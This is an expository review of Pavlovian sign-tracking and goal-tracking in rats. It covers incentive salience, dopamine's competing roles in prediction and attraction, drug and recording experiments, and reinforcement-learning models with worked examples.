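When the need for salt is 1, the moderate solution is worth 0.5 and the strong one 1 − 2 = −1. When the need rises to 3, the same formulas give values of 1.5 and 1, so the strong solution has become attractive but the moderate one is still better.

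With these numbers, though, the rat would prefer the strong solution once its need exceeded 4. Smith and Read acknowledge that rats haven't shown this reversal and suggest that no living animal could become that short of salt. They may be right, but they chose the numbers to show that the idea can work and didn't measure them in rats. A good test would offer rats several salt concentrations at several levels of need.

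### Knowing what the cue stands for

κ says how much a value changes. It doesn't say how the brain finds out that this particular lever is the one whose value should change. The number −1 cannot help, since a lever that preceded quinine might have the same value and ought to stay repellent when the rat needs salt. To pick out the right lever, the rat must have learned that it goes with *saltiness*.

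In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that Pavlovian values can be model-based, because the cue brings to mind what is coming and the body's present state then determines how much that is worth. Researchers had usually assumed that Pavlovian learning was model-free and reserved model-based learning for actions. Dayan and Berridge concede that the κ formula describes only the result of this process and that no one had yet worked out the steps.

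The process is unusual even for model-based learning. A planner normally relies on how good an outcome was in the past, and the rat has always found strong salt disgusting. The rat therefore needs a way to give a remembered taste a value it has never had. The mechanism may not need to be sophisticated, since rats without a cortex can still revalue what they have learned about salt when they first need it.

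In other experiments, rats that had learned an *action* for salt didn't work harder at it when they first became deficient. They did so only after tasting the salt again while deficient. Dayan and Berridge consider one possible explanation, that rats can work out the salt's new value with either a cue or an action but trust it less when they must also judge whether an action will produce the salt. Attraction to a cue may thus keep up with the body's needs better than deliberate work does.

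Sign-tracking sometimes survives after illness has made the food aversive, which is puzzling if cues bring particular rewards to mind. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training can make the expected reward less specific, which they call defocusing. A rat might come to expect "tasty food" rather than banana pellets, so an aversion to banana pellets would have little effect on what the cue evokes. They also suspect that a bodily need changes a cue's value more directly than illness does, because the aversion caused by illness has to compete with older, pleasant memories of the same food.

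Defocusing is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because a rat with a sufficiently vague expectation behaves much like one with only a stored number. Dayan and Berridge note that news could change a vague expectation but not a stored number. For example, someone who reads that street food in one city is unhygienic may lose interest in the smell of cooking there, even without being able to tell what the dish is. It is not obvious how to test this in a rat.

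### Is it pleasure, and is it one thing?

Wise objected that taste reactions only measure whether an animal accepts or rejects food, and so add little to measuring how much it eats. Berridge and Robinson reply with cases in which taste reactions did not match intake. After damage to part of the amygdala, salt-deficient rats did not drink more salt water, or even swallow more when it was pumped into their mouths, yet their faces showed the normal increase in pleasure. Rats that have eaten their fill refuse more food without showing disgust. The rats without dopamine ate nothing but still reacted normally to sugar.

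These cases are a good answer to Wise's point. Linda Parker's laboratory raised a separate challenge when it found that a dopamine-blocking drug seemed to reduce pleasure reactions to tastes that lasted more than a few minutes. Researchers from both sides later repeated the work together and did not replicate the result.

The method can't show that a rat feels anything, though Berridge and Robinson don't claim that it does. The more serious limit is that it works only for tastes. If a rat or mouse with altered dopamine reacts normally to sugar, dopamine could still contribute to other pleasures. Drugs that raise dopamine can make people euphoric, which Berridge and Robinson discuss as a possible problem for their theory.

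Whether "wanting" is a single process is less settled. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists three marks of a cue with incentive salience: it attracts approach, animals will work for it, and it triggers bursts of effort. These don't always occur together, since rats will work to hear a tone that they never approach. The same list counts goal-tracking as a form of approach, whereas most researchers on sign-tracking treat it as the behaviour of rats that give the cue less incentive salience. With such a flexible definition, two laboratories can both call a cue "wanted" and mean different things.

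Some researchers propose a narrower role for dopamine, in which its background level sets how vigorously an animal acts or how much effort it will make. This would explain the starving rats just as well, since an animal that cannot summon effort might enjoy sugar and still not walk to the dish. It explains the salt experiment less well, because a general rise in vigour should have affected the sugar lever too. Attention alone doesn't explain that experiment either, because the rats also paid attention to the salt lever when they were backing away from it.

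The theory may be so flexible that no result could refute it. Researchers infer "wanting" from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and κ can take whatever value fits. A modeller could fit most results after the fact by choosing between two formulas, setting a separate κ for each appetite and deciding whether expectations are blurred.

The main experiments could have gone against the theory. Rats without dopamine might have stopped reacting to sugar with pleasure, and salt-deficient rats might have avoided the lever until they had tasted salt again. Either result would have contradicted a claim that Berridge and his colleagues had already published. The general claim that pursuit, pleasure and past learning can vary independently has therefore passed real tests. The more specific claim, that a single quantity called incentive salience drives approach, work and bursts of effort, has not been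 tested as severely. A severe test would measure all three in the same animals, with the same cue, while changing dopamine or bodily need. The theory would lose support if the three changed in different directions.

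## What dopamine does in the two kinds of animal

Researchers have compared sign-trackers with goal-trackers to test whether dopamine teaches animals what predicts a reward or whether it makes the cues for a reward attractive.

### Two accounts and their predictions

Dopamine neurons fire in a brief burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably precedes the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead. In 1996 Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski proposed that these bursts signal the reward prediction error. In the earlier worked example, that error moves from the pellet to the lever in the same way. Berridge and Robinson argued instead that animals can learn predictions without dopamine, and that dopamine gives a cue its incentive salience.

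Most experimental results fit both accounts, because a cue usually becomes more attractive as it becomes a better predictor, but the accounts predict different results for the two kinds of rat. If the dopamine bursts carry the prediction error, and both kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever precedes food, both should show a dopamine signal that grows at the lever and shrinks at the pellet. If the bursts make the lever attractive, the signal at the lever should grow more in sign-trackers. The attraction account makes no firm prediction about the signal at the pellet, because both kinds of rat want the pellet throughout.

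Drugs that block dopamine can also help separate its role in learning from its role in attraction. If dopamine is a teaching signal, an animal needs it while learning, but blocking it later should not immediately disturb what the animal already knows. Attraction, however, should depend on dopamine when the rat meets the lever.

| Test | If dopamine teaches predictions | If dopamine makes cues attractive |
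|---|---|---|
| Signal at the lever during training | Grows equally in both kinds of rat | Grows more in sign-trackers |
| Signal at the pellet during training | Shrinks in both | No firm prediction |
| Blocking dopamine during training | Neither kind learns | Goal-trackers still learn |
| Blocking dopamine after training | Any decline is gradual | Sign-tracking drops at once |

### Dopamine signals during training

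Flagel and colleagues recorded dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, its inner part. They implanted thin carbon fibres and swept a voltage across them ten times a second. Dopamine molecules touching a fibre give up electrons at a characteristic voltage, so the current shows how much dopamine is present. The team took the highest reading from the three seconds after the lever appeared and another from the three seconds after the pellet arrived.

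Dopamine release was recorded in five rats from each of the two bred lines over six daily sessions. In the sign-tracking line, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the pellet shrank. In the goal-tracking line, both triggered dopamine release throughout, and neither response changed reliably. By the sixth session, the sign-tracking line had a larger response to the lever than the goal-tracking line (P = 0.04) and a smaller response to the pellet (P = 0.002). Another four rats from each line received levers and pellets at unrelated times and continued to release dopamine mainly in response to the pellets, so the shift in the sign-tracking line depended on the lever being paired with the pellet.

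The bred lines also differ in ways unrelated to learning about levers. Even before training, the sign-tracking line releases more dopamine in response to food. Flagel and colleagues therefore repeated the recordings in ordinary rats, of which six became sign-trackers and five became goal-trackers. The two groups began with similar dopamine responses to food, but the same difference developed between them. Four rats of each kind continued for ten sessions and the difference remained, so the goal-trackers were not just slower to reach the same pattern.

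The teaching account has trouble explaining the goal-trackers. They knew that the lever meant food, yet their dopamine still rose when the food arrived, as if it were a surprise. In sign-trackers, however, the dopamine signal closely matched a prediction error. It responded less to the pellet as the pellet became predictable, which the attraction account gives no reason to expect. The recordings are therefore evidence against the idea that animals learn every prediction through dopamine in the accumbens core, but sign-trackers could still learn to value the lever that way.

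Each group had five or six rats, so the study could have missed a real change in goal-trackers, although the same contrast appeared in two separate sets of rats, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Flagel and colleagues also acknowledge that goal-trackers might have prediction-error signals in other parts of the brain.

In a later experiment, Singer and colleagues covered the lever so that sign-trackers could approach it but not bite or handle it, and the rats' dopamine signals came to resemble those of goal-trackers. The usual sign-tracker pattern may therefore be related to gnawing the lever. Alternatively, the cover may have made the lever a weaker signal of food.

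### Blocking dopamine while rats learn

Flagel and colleagues also gave bred rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, an hour before each of the first seven training sessions. The drug group had 22 rats from the sign-tracking line and 16 from the goal-tracking line. While the drug was active, rats from both lines responded much less than controls injected with saline.

Before the eighth session, every rat received saline so that the experimenters could see what it had learned. The goal-tracking line visited the cup about as much as its ten controls did (P ≥ 0.6). These rats had evidently learned while on the drug, even though it kept them from showing it. The sign-tracking line contacted the lever far less than its own ten controls did and behaved much like rats on their first day of training.

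This is the best-known evidence that dopamine is necessary for learning to sign-track but not for learning to goal-track. If dopamine only makes the lever attractive, however, rats from the sign-tracking line should still have learned under the drug that the lever precedes food and could have gone to the cup, but they did not do that either. They may have known that food was coming but not been inclined to wait at the cup, though nothing in their behaviour shows that they had learned anything.

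The rats had also eaten from the cup before they received any drug, and the goal-tracking line preferred the cup to the lever from the first training session, so some of the cup visits in session 8 may have come from a general habit of checking the cup. Habit is unlikely to explain all of them, since the drug-treated rats visited more in session 8 than untreated rats of the same line had in session 1. But the experimenters counted visits only while the lever was out and did not subtract the rate of visits at other times.

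Flagel and colleagues gave the drug to trained rats too, 14 from each line. The two larger doses reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. They also affected how often the rats poked their noses into an unrelated hole, so the drug may simply have made the rats less active.

### Blocking dopamine in the accumbens core

In *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core in the expression of Pavlovian-conditioned responses*, Saunders and Robinson (2012) dealt with this problem by injecting flupenthixol directly into the accumbens core through fine tubes. They first trained 42 ordinary rats for eight days without the drug. On later test days, each rat received an inactive liquid or one of three doses of the drug. The table shows the share of trials on which the rats went to the lever first, to the cup first or to neither, after the inactive liquid and after the highest dose.

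| Type of rat | Lever | Cup | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-trackers | 97% → 43% | 0% → 15% | 3% → 42% |
| Intermediates | 41% → 19% | 42% → 40% | 17% → 41% |
| Goal-trackers | 16% → 8% | 78% → 70% | 6% → 22% |

The drug roughly halved approaches to the lever in every type of rat and had little effect on approaches to the cup. The intermediates are especially informative because the same animals approached the lever much less but the cup nearly as often as before. When they visited both in a trial, they normally went to the lever first, but under the drug they tended to go to the cup first.

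Slower movement can't explain this, because the rats visited the cup between lever presentations as often as before. Deflecting a lever takes more effort than putting a head into a cup, so Saunders and Robinson also filmed eight sign-trackers and counted any approach that ended in a touch, however light. Approaches still fell sharply, but the rats turned towards the lever on more than 90 per cent of trials with or without the drug, so they still noticed it.

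Saunders and Robinson also tested whether the drug worked by making the rats learn that the lever had lost its value. Without a dopamine burst, the brain might treat a pellet as if it had never arrived, and sign-tracking would then fade as it does in extinction. Sign-tracking did decline gradually in the first test, but that test began only ten minutes after the injection. When they waited 35 minutes with 11 new sign-trackers, lever contacts were at their lowest from the first trial. When pellets were actually withheld, the same rats began at their usual rate and then slowed down.

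Sign-tracking therefore needs dopamine when the rat meets the lever, as the attraction account predicts. The experiment can't show whether learning also needs dopamine, because the rats had finished their training before they received the drug. The drug also affected the goal-trackers, which were slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cup at the highest dose (P = 0.04).

### A click in place of the lever

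Flagel and colleagues compared rats bred to respond differently, so their results could reflect either the kind of response or the kind of rat. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, separated these possibilities by using one kind of rat and two cues. Their male Wistar rats came from a supply in which more than 95 per cent sign-track to a lever. Before each pellet, half the rats saw a lever come out for ten seconds and the other half heard ten seconds of clicks, which make even these rats go to the cup. The rats received a drug or saline before sessions 1 to 7 and then had five sessions without injections.

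| | Flagel and colleagues | Roughley and Killcross |
|---|---|---|
| Why some rats went to the cup | Breeding | The cue was a click |
| Flupenthixol dose | 0.225 mg/kg | 0.5 mg/kg |
| Measure of goal-tracking | Cup visits during the cue | Cup visits during the cue, minus visits in the ten seconds before it |
| Drug-free sessions | One | Five |
| Learning to sign-track under flupenthixol | Impaired | Impaired |
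| Learning to goal-track under flupenthixol | Normal | Impaired |

With 12 rats in each group, flupenthixol impaired lever pressing, even after the injections stopped. Visits to the cup during the clicks seemed to recover completely, as Flagel and colleagues had found. But a rat that expects food when it hears clicks should visit the cup more during the clicks than before them. When Roughley and Killcross subtracted the visits made before the clicks, the drug-treated rats were clearly behind the controls in session 8. They caught up over the following sessions, and averaged over all five sessions, their deficit was not quite significant (P = 0.09). This suggests that the drug delayed learning rather than preventing it completely.

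Drugs with narrower effects gave clearer results. Dopamine acts on two families of receptors, D1 and D2, and Roughley and Killcross blocked each family separately in groups of eight rats. Blocking D1 receptors impaired learning about both the lever and the clicks, and the impairments continued into the drug-free sessions. Blocking D2 receptors impaired learning to approach the lever. It also reduced visits to the cup, but only while the rats were receiving the drug.

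Roughley and Killcross tentatively propose that animals need D1 receptors to learn that a cue predicts food and D2 receptors to become attracted to the cue. D1 receptors could plausibly serve this learning role because stimulating them takes the high concentrations of dopamine released in a burst. Macpherson and Hikida (2018) also found in mice that accumbens neurons with D1 receptors control learning to sign-track (*Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine D1-Receptor-Expressing Neurons Control the Acquisition of Sign-Tracking*). Roughley and Killcross's experiments are limited evidence for such a clear division, because they used eight rats per group and drugs that reach the whole brain and also act on closely related receptors within each family.

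The two laboratories could disagree about goal-tracking for several reasons. The baseline correction may explain the whole disagreement, since their results match without it. The higher dose may also have mattered. Or the goal-tracking line may not need dopamine for this kind of learning, for some reason unrelated to where the rats go. Finally, sign-trackers that hear clicks may become attracted to the cup itself, which would make their visits a form of sign-tracking aimed at the cup. Roughley and Killcross consider this unlikely because blocking D2 receptors impaired learning about the lever but not about the clicks.

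The D1 result is the more serious challenge to Flagel and colleagues, because it held after the baseline correction and lasted over several drug-free days. It also agrees with earlier experiments in which rodents needed dopamine to learn to approach a food cup. Some goal-trackers may learn without dopamine, but goal-tracking in general does not seem independent of it.

### Newer recordings and a boosted signal

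In the recordings by Flagel and colleagues, the sign-trackers' dopamine signal at the lever grew with training. Herring and colleagues used a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it and obtained usable recordings from 15 adolescent rats. The four that became sign-trackers already had a larger dopamine response to the lever than the others on day 1 (P = 0.04). The five that became goal-trackers had only a small response throughout, even when some of them were retested as adults. In the six intermediates, the response grew as they began to approach the lever more.

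A difference this early suggests that some rats are disposed to respond strongly to the lever before they have learned much about it. But the first session contained 25 pairings, so some of the difference may reflect rapid learning. The comparison also included only four sign-trackers, and the difference in the signal's peak, a second measure, fell just short of significance (P = 0.06). Herring and colleagues could not check whether the signal at the pellet shrank, because they often lost the recording when a rat put its head into the cup.

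Across sessions, rats with larger dopamine responses to the lever pressed it more but did not visit the cup more. The relation was modest, explaining about 16 per cent of the variation in pressing. Activity in the neurons that receive the dopamine distinguishes the two behaviours less clearly. Gillis and Morrison (2019) found that accumbens neurons' responses to the lever reflected how vigorously rats performed either behaviour, so a strong response does not by itself show that a rat is attracted to the lever. Responses to the food declined prominently only in sign-trackers.

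The neurons themselves may also differ. In *Individual Variation in Intrinsic Neuronal Properties of Nucleus Accumbens Core and Shell*, María-Ríos, Murphy and Morrow (2025) recorded from brain slices and found that neurons in the core fired least readily in sign-trackers. They made the slices one to three weeks after training, so the difference could be a cause of sign-tracking or a result of it.

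Changing dopamine tests its role more directly than recording it does. In a 2025 experiment from Sara Morrison's laboratory, which Jefferson describes for the University of Pittsburgh, researchers boosted rats' dopamine output and then withdrew the boost. For a few days the rats reacted as if the boosted level were normal, and then their sign-tracking began to improve again. The researchers compared the procedure to giving a bigger reward and then taking half of it away.

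The prediction-error formula could explain this. A rat that has come to expect an enhanced reward gets a negative error from an ordinary one, and it can resume learning only after its expectation has fallen. But the behaviour that dopamine was training was attraction to a lever, so the experiment supports parts of both accounts.

Differences in dopamine receptors may help explain why some rats sign-track more than others. Amissah, Tripi and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach*, injected 47 male rats with a drug that stimulates D2 receptors and measured how much they moved. In later training, the more sensitive half contacted the lever more than the other half but did not differ in visits to the cup. This fits the link that Roughley and Killcross found between D2 receptors and contacting the lever. Rats that were also sensitive to a D1 stimulant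 had the highest sign-tracking scores, but there were only six.

These are correlations, and the "sensitive" rats had also moved more after an injection of plain saline. So Amissah and colleagues may have partly measured how active a rat is, or how strongly it reacts to being injected. But general activity isn't an obvious explanation for the sign-tracking, because activity in a new place doesn't predict sign-tracking in ordinary rats.

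### Acetylcholine and other transmitters

Other brain chemicals besides dopamine also shift rats along the scale between sign-tracking and goal-tracking. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2026) review experiments on several of them in *Beyond dopamine*. Acetylcholine, which acts on muscarinic and nicotinic receptors, has some of the most extensive evidence. Blocking muscarinic receptors made rats approach the lever less and the cup more. Blocking nicotinic receptors reduced contact with the lever without significantly changing visits to the cup.

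In another experiment, a drug that blocked the transporter neurons use to take up choline, the raw material for acetylcholine, moved goal-trackers towards the lever. This is nearly the opposite of what would happen if acetylcholine promoted sign-tracking, as the earlier results might suggest. Datta and colleagues suggest that acetylcholine in the cortex supports the attention that goal-trackers rely on. Acetylcholine in the accumbens evidently has other effects. In the omission experiment by Townsend and colleagues, blocking muscarinic receptors there made rats adapt to the new rule from the start, whereas blocking nicotinic receptors at first made them engage with the lever more. Nicotine, which stimulates nicotinic receptors, has increased sign-tracking in some experiments, goal-tracking in others and both in still others.

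Some transmitters affect sign-tracking through dopamine. The brain's own cannabis-like substances act on CB1 receptors in the ventral tegmental area, which contains the dopamine neurons that supply the accumbens. Blocking these receptors reduces both dopamine release at the cue and sign-trackers' contact with the lever. Datta and colleagues consider these findings coherent, but a drug that stimulates cannabinoid receptors throughout the body also reduced sign-tracking, so more cannabinoid activity does not always make the cue more attractive.

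The evidence on serotonin is more limited. Rats approached cues more after a toxin damaged their serotonin neurons, but they did so whether or not the cue signalled food. Rats with a genetic alteration of the serotonin system sign-tracked and goal-tracked normally.

### Whether the two accounts still compete

Both accounts have failed in their strongest forms. Dopamine does more than teach, because blocking it in a trained rat makes the rat abandon the lever on the first trial. It also does more than make cues attractive, since blocking D1 receptors impairs learning to visit a cup when clicks sound. Roughley and Killcross also point to experiments by Sharpe and colleagues in which rats needed dopamine to learn that one neutral stimulus follows another, when there was no reward to make either attractive.

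The more moderate versions of the two accounts are compatible. Prediction errors could build up a cue's value over many trials, and dopamine could then turn that value into attraction when the animal meets the cue. Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula of this form, in which the animal's current state adjusts a learned value. The two camps have also come closer, since Peter Dayan, who helped propose the prediction-error account, later wrote with Berridge about how cues become attractive.

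An experiment by Saunders, Richard and colleagues shows how closely teaching and attraction are connected. They used light to make dopamine neurons fire briefly whenever a neutral cue appeared, without giving the animals food or any other reward. The cue began to evoke conditioned behaviour and to activate dopamine neurons by itself, so the artificial bursts had acted as a teaching signal.

The remaining dispute is about how much of dopamine's role is prediction. Any account has to explain why lengthening the wait between trials changes both dopamine signals and behaviour. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) weakened the relation between cue and reward in mice and concluded, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, that both dopamine and behaviour follow how well the cue predicts what is coming. *Dopamine supports reward prediction to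 constrain reward seeking* (2025) argues that the dopamine a cue releases helps rats to predict the reward and thereby restrains their pursuit of it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the view that more dopamine at the cue simply means more "wanting".

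## Reinforcement-learning models of the cue's acquired value

A learner that chooses each action for the food it brings has no reason to visit the lever, because a rat at the lever must still walk to the cup to eat. If later food counts for less, the detour also makes going to the lever less valuable than going straight to the cup. Suppose that each action of delay multiplies a pellet's value by 0.8. A rat that goes to the cup, waits there and eats gets its pellet on the third action, so going to the cup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A rat that goes to the lever, gnaws it, walks to the cup and eats gets the pellet one action later, so going to the lever is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

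After enough trials, a standard reinforcement-learning program learns this difference and behaves like a goal-tracker. Modellers have to add something to the program to make a simulated animal sign-track, and their models differ mainly in what they add.

### A bonus for approach

In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) added a bonus for approaching a cue, proportional to the reward the animal currently expects. They used this bonus to explain why pigeons keep pecking a key even when each peck cancels the grain.

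Their simulated pigeon has two actions. Withholding a peck earns 1 and pecking earns 0. The bird learns the worth of each action, written q, and its average reward per trial, v. It then scores the actions like this:

Withhold: (1 − ω)(q_withhold − v)

Peck: (1 − ω)(q_peck − v) + ωv

Each bracket is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the bird's average. The last term, ωv, is the bonus for approach. The weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much this bonus counts relative to what the bird has learned about consequences.

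A rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so that the bird usually takes the higher-scoring action but not always:

Probability of withholding = 1 / (1 + e^(−µ × (score for withholding − score for pecking)))

A larger µ makes the bird follow small differences more strictly. Once learning has settled, q is 1 for withholding and 0 for pecking. The average reward v then equals the share of trials on which the bird withholds, because it eats only on those trials. The table shows this calculation for µ = 5.

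| ω | Average reward v | Score for withholding | Score for pecking | Trials with a peck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.04 | −0.57 | 5% |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 62% |

In the last row, the bird knows that pecking earns nothing, yet it pecks on most trials. It withholds on the rest because each peck loses grain, which lowers v and so shrinks the bonus. Even with ω at 1, the bird would withhold on about 24 per cent of trials. The model therefore produces the partial, persistent pecking that most of the original pigeons showed under omission.

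Dayan and colleagues stress that the Pavlovian and instrumental parts of the model can share the same goal. For example, an animal may learn an action that turns on a food-paired light, then approach the light. The two can conflict because Pavlovian learning controls only a narrow set of actions, mostly approach and withdrawal. They cite chicks that could not learn to run away from food when that was the only way to get it, and Wolfgang Köhler's dogs, which had to go round a fence to reach food. A dog released far from the fence ran round it, but one released close to it ran straight at the food and got stuck.

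In a second simulation, an agent must cross an 8-by-12-square maze to reach food while a light that once signalled food shines elsewhere. When ω is small, the agent heads for the food. At intermediate values, it is drawn to the light instead from some starting squares, and at high values from almost all of them. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses a similar blend in an artificial agent, where Pavlovian values bias the choice of action.

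The bonus explains how approach can beat a better action, but Dayan and colleagues chose in advance to give it to pecking the key. They could just as easily have given it to standing at the grain hopper, so their model doesn't explain why the key attracts the bird, or why some animals go to the cue and others to the food.

### Storing values for objects

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, built a model in which neither approaching the lever nor approaching the food cup has a bonus of its own. When the lever appears, the simulated rat can go to the lever, go to the food cup or explore. The lever then retracts, the pellet drops, and the rat walks to the cup if it isn't already there.

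Two learning systems contribute to each choice. The model-based system learns where each action leads and which action ends in food. From this it works out the worth of every available action, Q, and subtracts the worth of the best one:

A = Q − Q_best

The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and all others have negative advantages. With the numbers from the start of this section, going to the cup has an advantage of 0 and going to the lever has an advantage of 0.51 − 0.64 = −0.13.

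The other system is model-free, but with an important change. An ordinary model-free learner stores a value for each whole situation, such as "lever out, rat at the cup". Lesaint and colleagues' learner stores a value for each object. Every action counts as directed at one object, and only that object's value changes:

V(object) ← V(object) + α[r + γV(best next object) − V(object)]

The rat uses a single value for the cup, both when the lever is out and between trials. If the rat looks into the cup between trials and finds nothing, that value falls, and the rat uses the lower value when the lever next appears.

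### Why the cup loses value

In a simplified example, the learning rate is 0.2, a pellet is worth 1 and there is no discounting. On each trial the rat collects one pellet from the cup, which moves the cup's value a fifth of the way towards 1. Each visit to the empty cup between trials then removes a fifth of the remaining value.

Suppose the rat makes three empty visits in every interval. The first pellet raises the cup's value from 0 to 0.2, and the three visits cut it to 0.10. The second pellet raises it to 0.28, and the visits cut it to 0.14. The value just before a trial stops changing when the gain and the losses cancel out. For n empty visits, this happens when

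V = 0.8ⁿ × (0.8V + 0.2)

With three visits, V settles near 0.17. With one, it settles near 0.44. Without any empty visits, it would approach 1.

The lever is absent between trials, so the rat never sees it without a pellet following. If the rat attends to the lever on each trial, the lever's value rises from 0.2 to 0.36 to 0.49, is near 0.9 after ten trials, and approaches 1. The cup has received the same number of pellets, but its value is much lower because the rat has also seen it empty.

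### From two sets of values to one choice

The model adds the two systems' outputs for each action:

P = (1 − ω)A + ωV

Here ω is the weight of the object values. A softmax rule then picks the action, with a temperature that corresponds to 1/µ in the pigeon model. The table uses the advantages and object values above and a temperature of 0.15, and leaves out exploring.

| ω | Score for lever | Score for cup (three empty visits) | Chooses lever (three empty visits) | Chooses lever (one empty visit) |
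|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 37% | 35% |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 52% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 91% | 81% |

Rats with a high ω sign-track, those with a low ω goal-track, and those in between alternate. Because the detour to the lever carries such a small penalty, even a modest ω is enough to make a rat sign-track. The goal-trackers in the original simulations had values below 0.05.

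Lesaint and colleagues also tried combining a model-based system with an ordinary model-free one, but this produced no sign-trackers. An ordinary model-free learner stores separate values for "cup while the lever is out" and "cup between trials", so finding the cup empty between trials doesn't lower the value of going to it while the lever is out. After enough training, it reaches the same values as the model-based system, 0.64 for going to the cup and 0.51 for going to the lever. Any weighted average of the two systems therefore also favours the cup.

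Other combinations produced both sign-trackers and goal-trackers. One extended Dayan and colleagues' bonus to the several steps of a lever trial, and another gave separate bonuses to the lever and the cup. Behavioural data alone can't distinguish these models from the one with object values. But a model that gives a bonus only to the lever doesn't easily explain why goal-trackers nibble and sniff the food cup much as sign-trackers do the lever.

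Object values can also explain why rats work to see the lever in the nose-poke test. The lever has a high value for sign-trackers, so an action that brings it out is rewarding in itself. If this explanation is right, the poking should fade as the lever keeps appearing without food.

Lesaint and colleagues applied the same idea to the pigeons that neglected a permanently lit key when another key lit up just before the grain. In this simulation the permanent key loses value between trials, as the cup does for rats. But the pigeon simulation assumes that an object loses value merely by being present without food, whereas in the rat account the animal has to check the cup for it to lose value.

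### Dopamine in the simulated rats

Lesaint and colleagues chose the model's settings to match only the rats' approach behaviour. They then compared the prediction errors in the object-value system with the dopamine recordings by Flagel and colleagues. As in the recordings, the error moved from the pellet to the lever in simulated sign-trackers, whereas in simulated goal-trackers an error appeared at the lever and another remained at the pellet.

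In the worked example, a rat attending to the lever expects a full pellet and gets one, so its error at the pellet is close to 0. A rat attending to the cup starts the trial expecting a value of only 0.17, so its error at the pellet is 0.83. More training doesn't remove this error, because the cup loses value again during each interval between trials.

Heck and colleagues count the goal-trackers' lasting response to the pellet against a pure prediction-error account of dopamine. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, that response is a prediction error about the cup. The rat's model-based system can predict the food while its object-value system still produces an error. This is a real alternative to the incentive-salience reading of those recordings, although the recordings were already public when Lesaint and colleagues built the model.

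The model also predicted that in intermediate rats, whose dopamine nobody had then measured, the dopamine response to the lever would grow with training while a smaller response to the pellet remained. Later recordings by Herring and colleagues support the predicted growth in the lever response but can't test the prediction about the pellet. Lesaint and colleagues had themselves called the prediction weak, because "intermediate" covers such varied behaviour.

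The simulations imitated the dopamine blocker flupenthixol by reducing the prediction errors and making choices more random. The simulated sign-trackers then learned almost nothing. The goal-trackers learned through the model-based system, which doesn't use reward prediction errors, and went to the cup once the simulated drug had worn off. Models made of two model-free systems could not reproduce this result, because the simulated drug stopped both systems from learning.

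This success matters only as far as the original finding can be trusted, and Roughley and Killcross's D1 result calls that finding into question. But their rats were mostly sign-trackers responding to a click, and a rat with a high ω might go to the cup because of the cup's value as an object.

Two other drug results go against the model more clearly. When Saunders and Robinson blocked dopamine in the accumbens core of trained rats, sign-tracking was already low on the first trial. The simulated drug changes only learning, so it needs several trials to have any effect. The κ model, in which the body's state adjusts a cue's pull when the animal meets it, accounts for an immediate change better. The second problem is that softmax always selects an action, so when the simulated drug makes the lever less attractive, the simulated rat goes to the cup more. Many of the real sign-trackers went to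 neither.

### Changing the wait between trials

A shorter wait between trials should leave rats less time to visit the cup when it is empty. If those visits lower the cup's value, shortening the wait should make the cup attract more rats and make the pellet less surprising. Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*. They trained 7 rats with an average wait of 60 seconds and 12 rats with an average of 120. All had 25 trials a day for ten days while electrodes measured dopamine in the accumbens core.

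| | 60-second wait | 120-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time with head in the cup, per wait | 6.8 seconds | 15.1 seconds |
| Approach index, days 1–5 | −0.38 | 0.10 |
| Approach index, days 6–10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Average dopamine response to the pellet | Not reliably above baseline | Above baseline |

The rats with the longer wait sign-tracked more and released more dopamine when the pellet arrived, as the model predicted. Within each group, this dopamine release was also higher in sessions when the rats spent longer in the empty cup. The relation was weak. Time in the cup accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in dopamine release in the long-wait group and 8 per cent in the short-wait group.

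The result deserves attention because the prediction preceded it and concerned something as ordinary as the length of a wait, but the statistics are less impressive. The main comparisons treat 180 recording sessions from only 19 rats as separate observations. When Lee and colleagues averaged each rat's sessions first, the dopamine differences had t values of 1.87 at the lever and 1.83 at the pellet. With so few rats, these values pass the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, and then only narrowly. Such a test is defensible for the pellet, where the model predicted the direction of the difference.

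The behavioural difference was also much smaller by the second half of training, because the short-wait rats had shifted towards the lever. The short wait may have delayed sign-tracking more than prevented it.

### What the model missed

Filming or counting behaviour over the full eight seconds shows some rats switching from the cup to the lever within a trial, which a model with one choice per trial can't represent. After the first few days, the short-wait rats put their heads into the cup for about two seconds when the lever appeared, then went to the lever. The long-wait rats went to the lever and stayed there. Lee and colleagues had also not expected the model to produce the larger dopamine response to the lever after long waits.

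In *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, François Cinotti and colleagues reran the model against these results. They found that the larger response to the lever had been implicit in it all along. The model stores a value for the surroundings as well as for the lever and cup, and this value also falls during a wait. The error at the lever's appearance is

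γ × (value of the best object) − value of the surroundings

so a long wait makes the lever a greater surprise.

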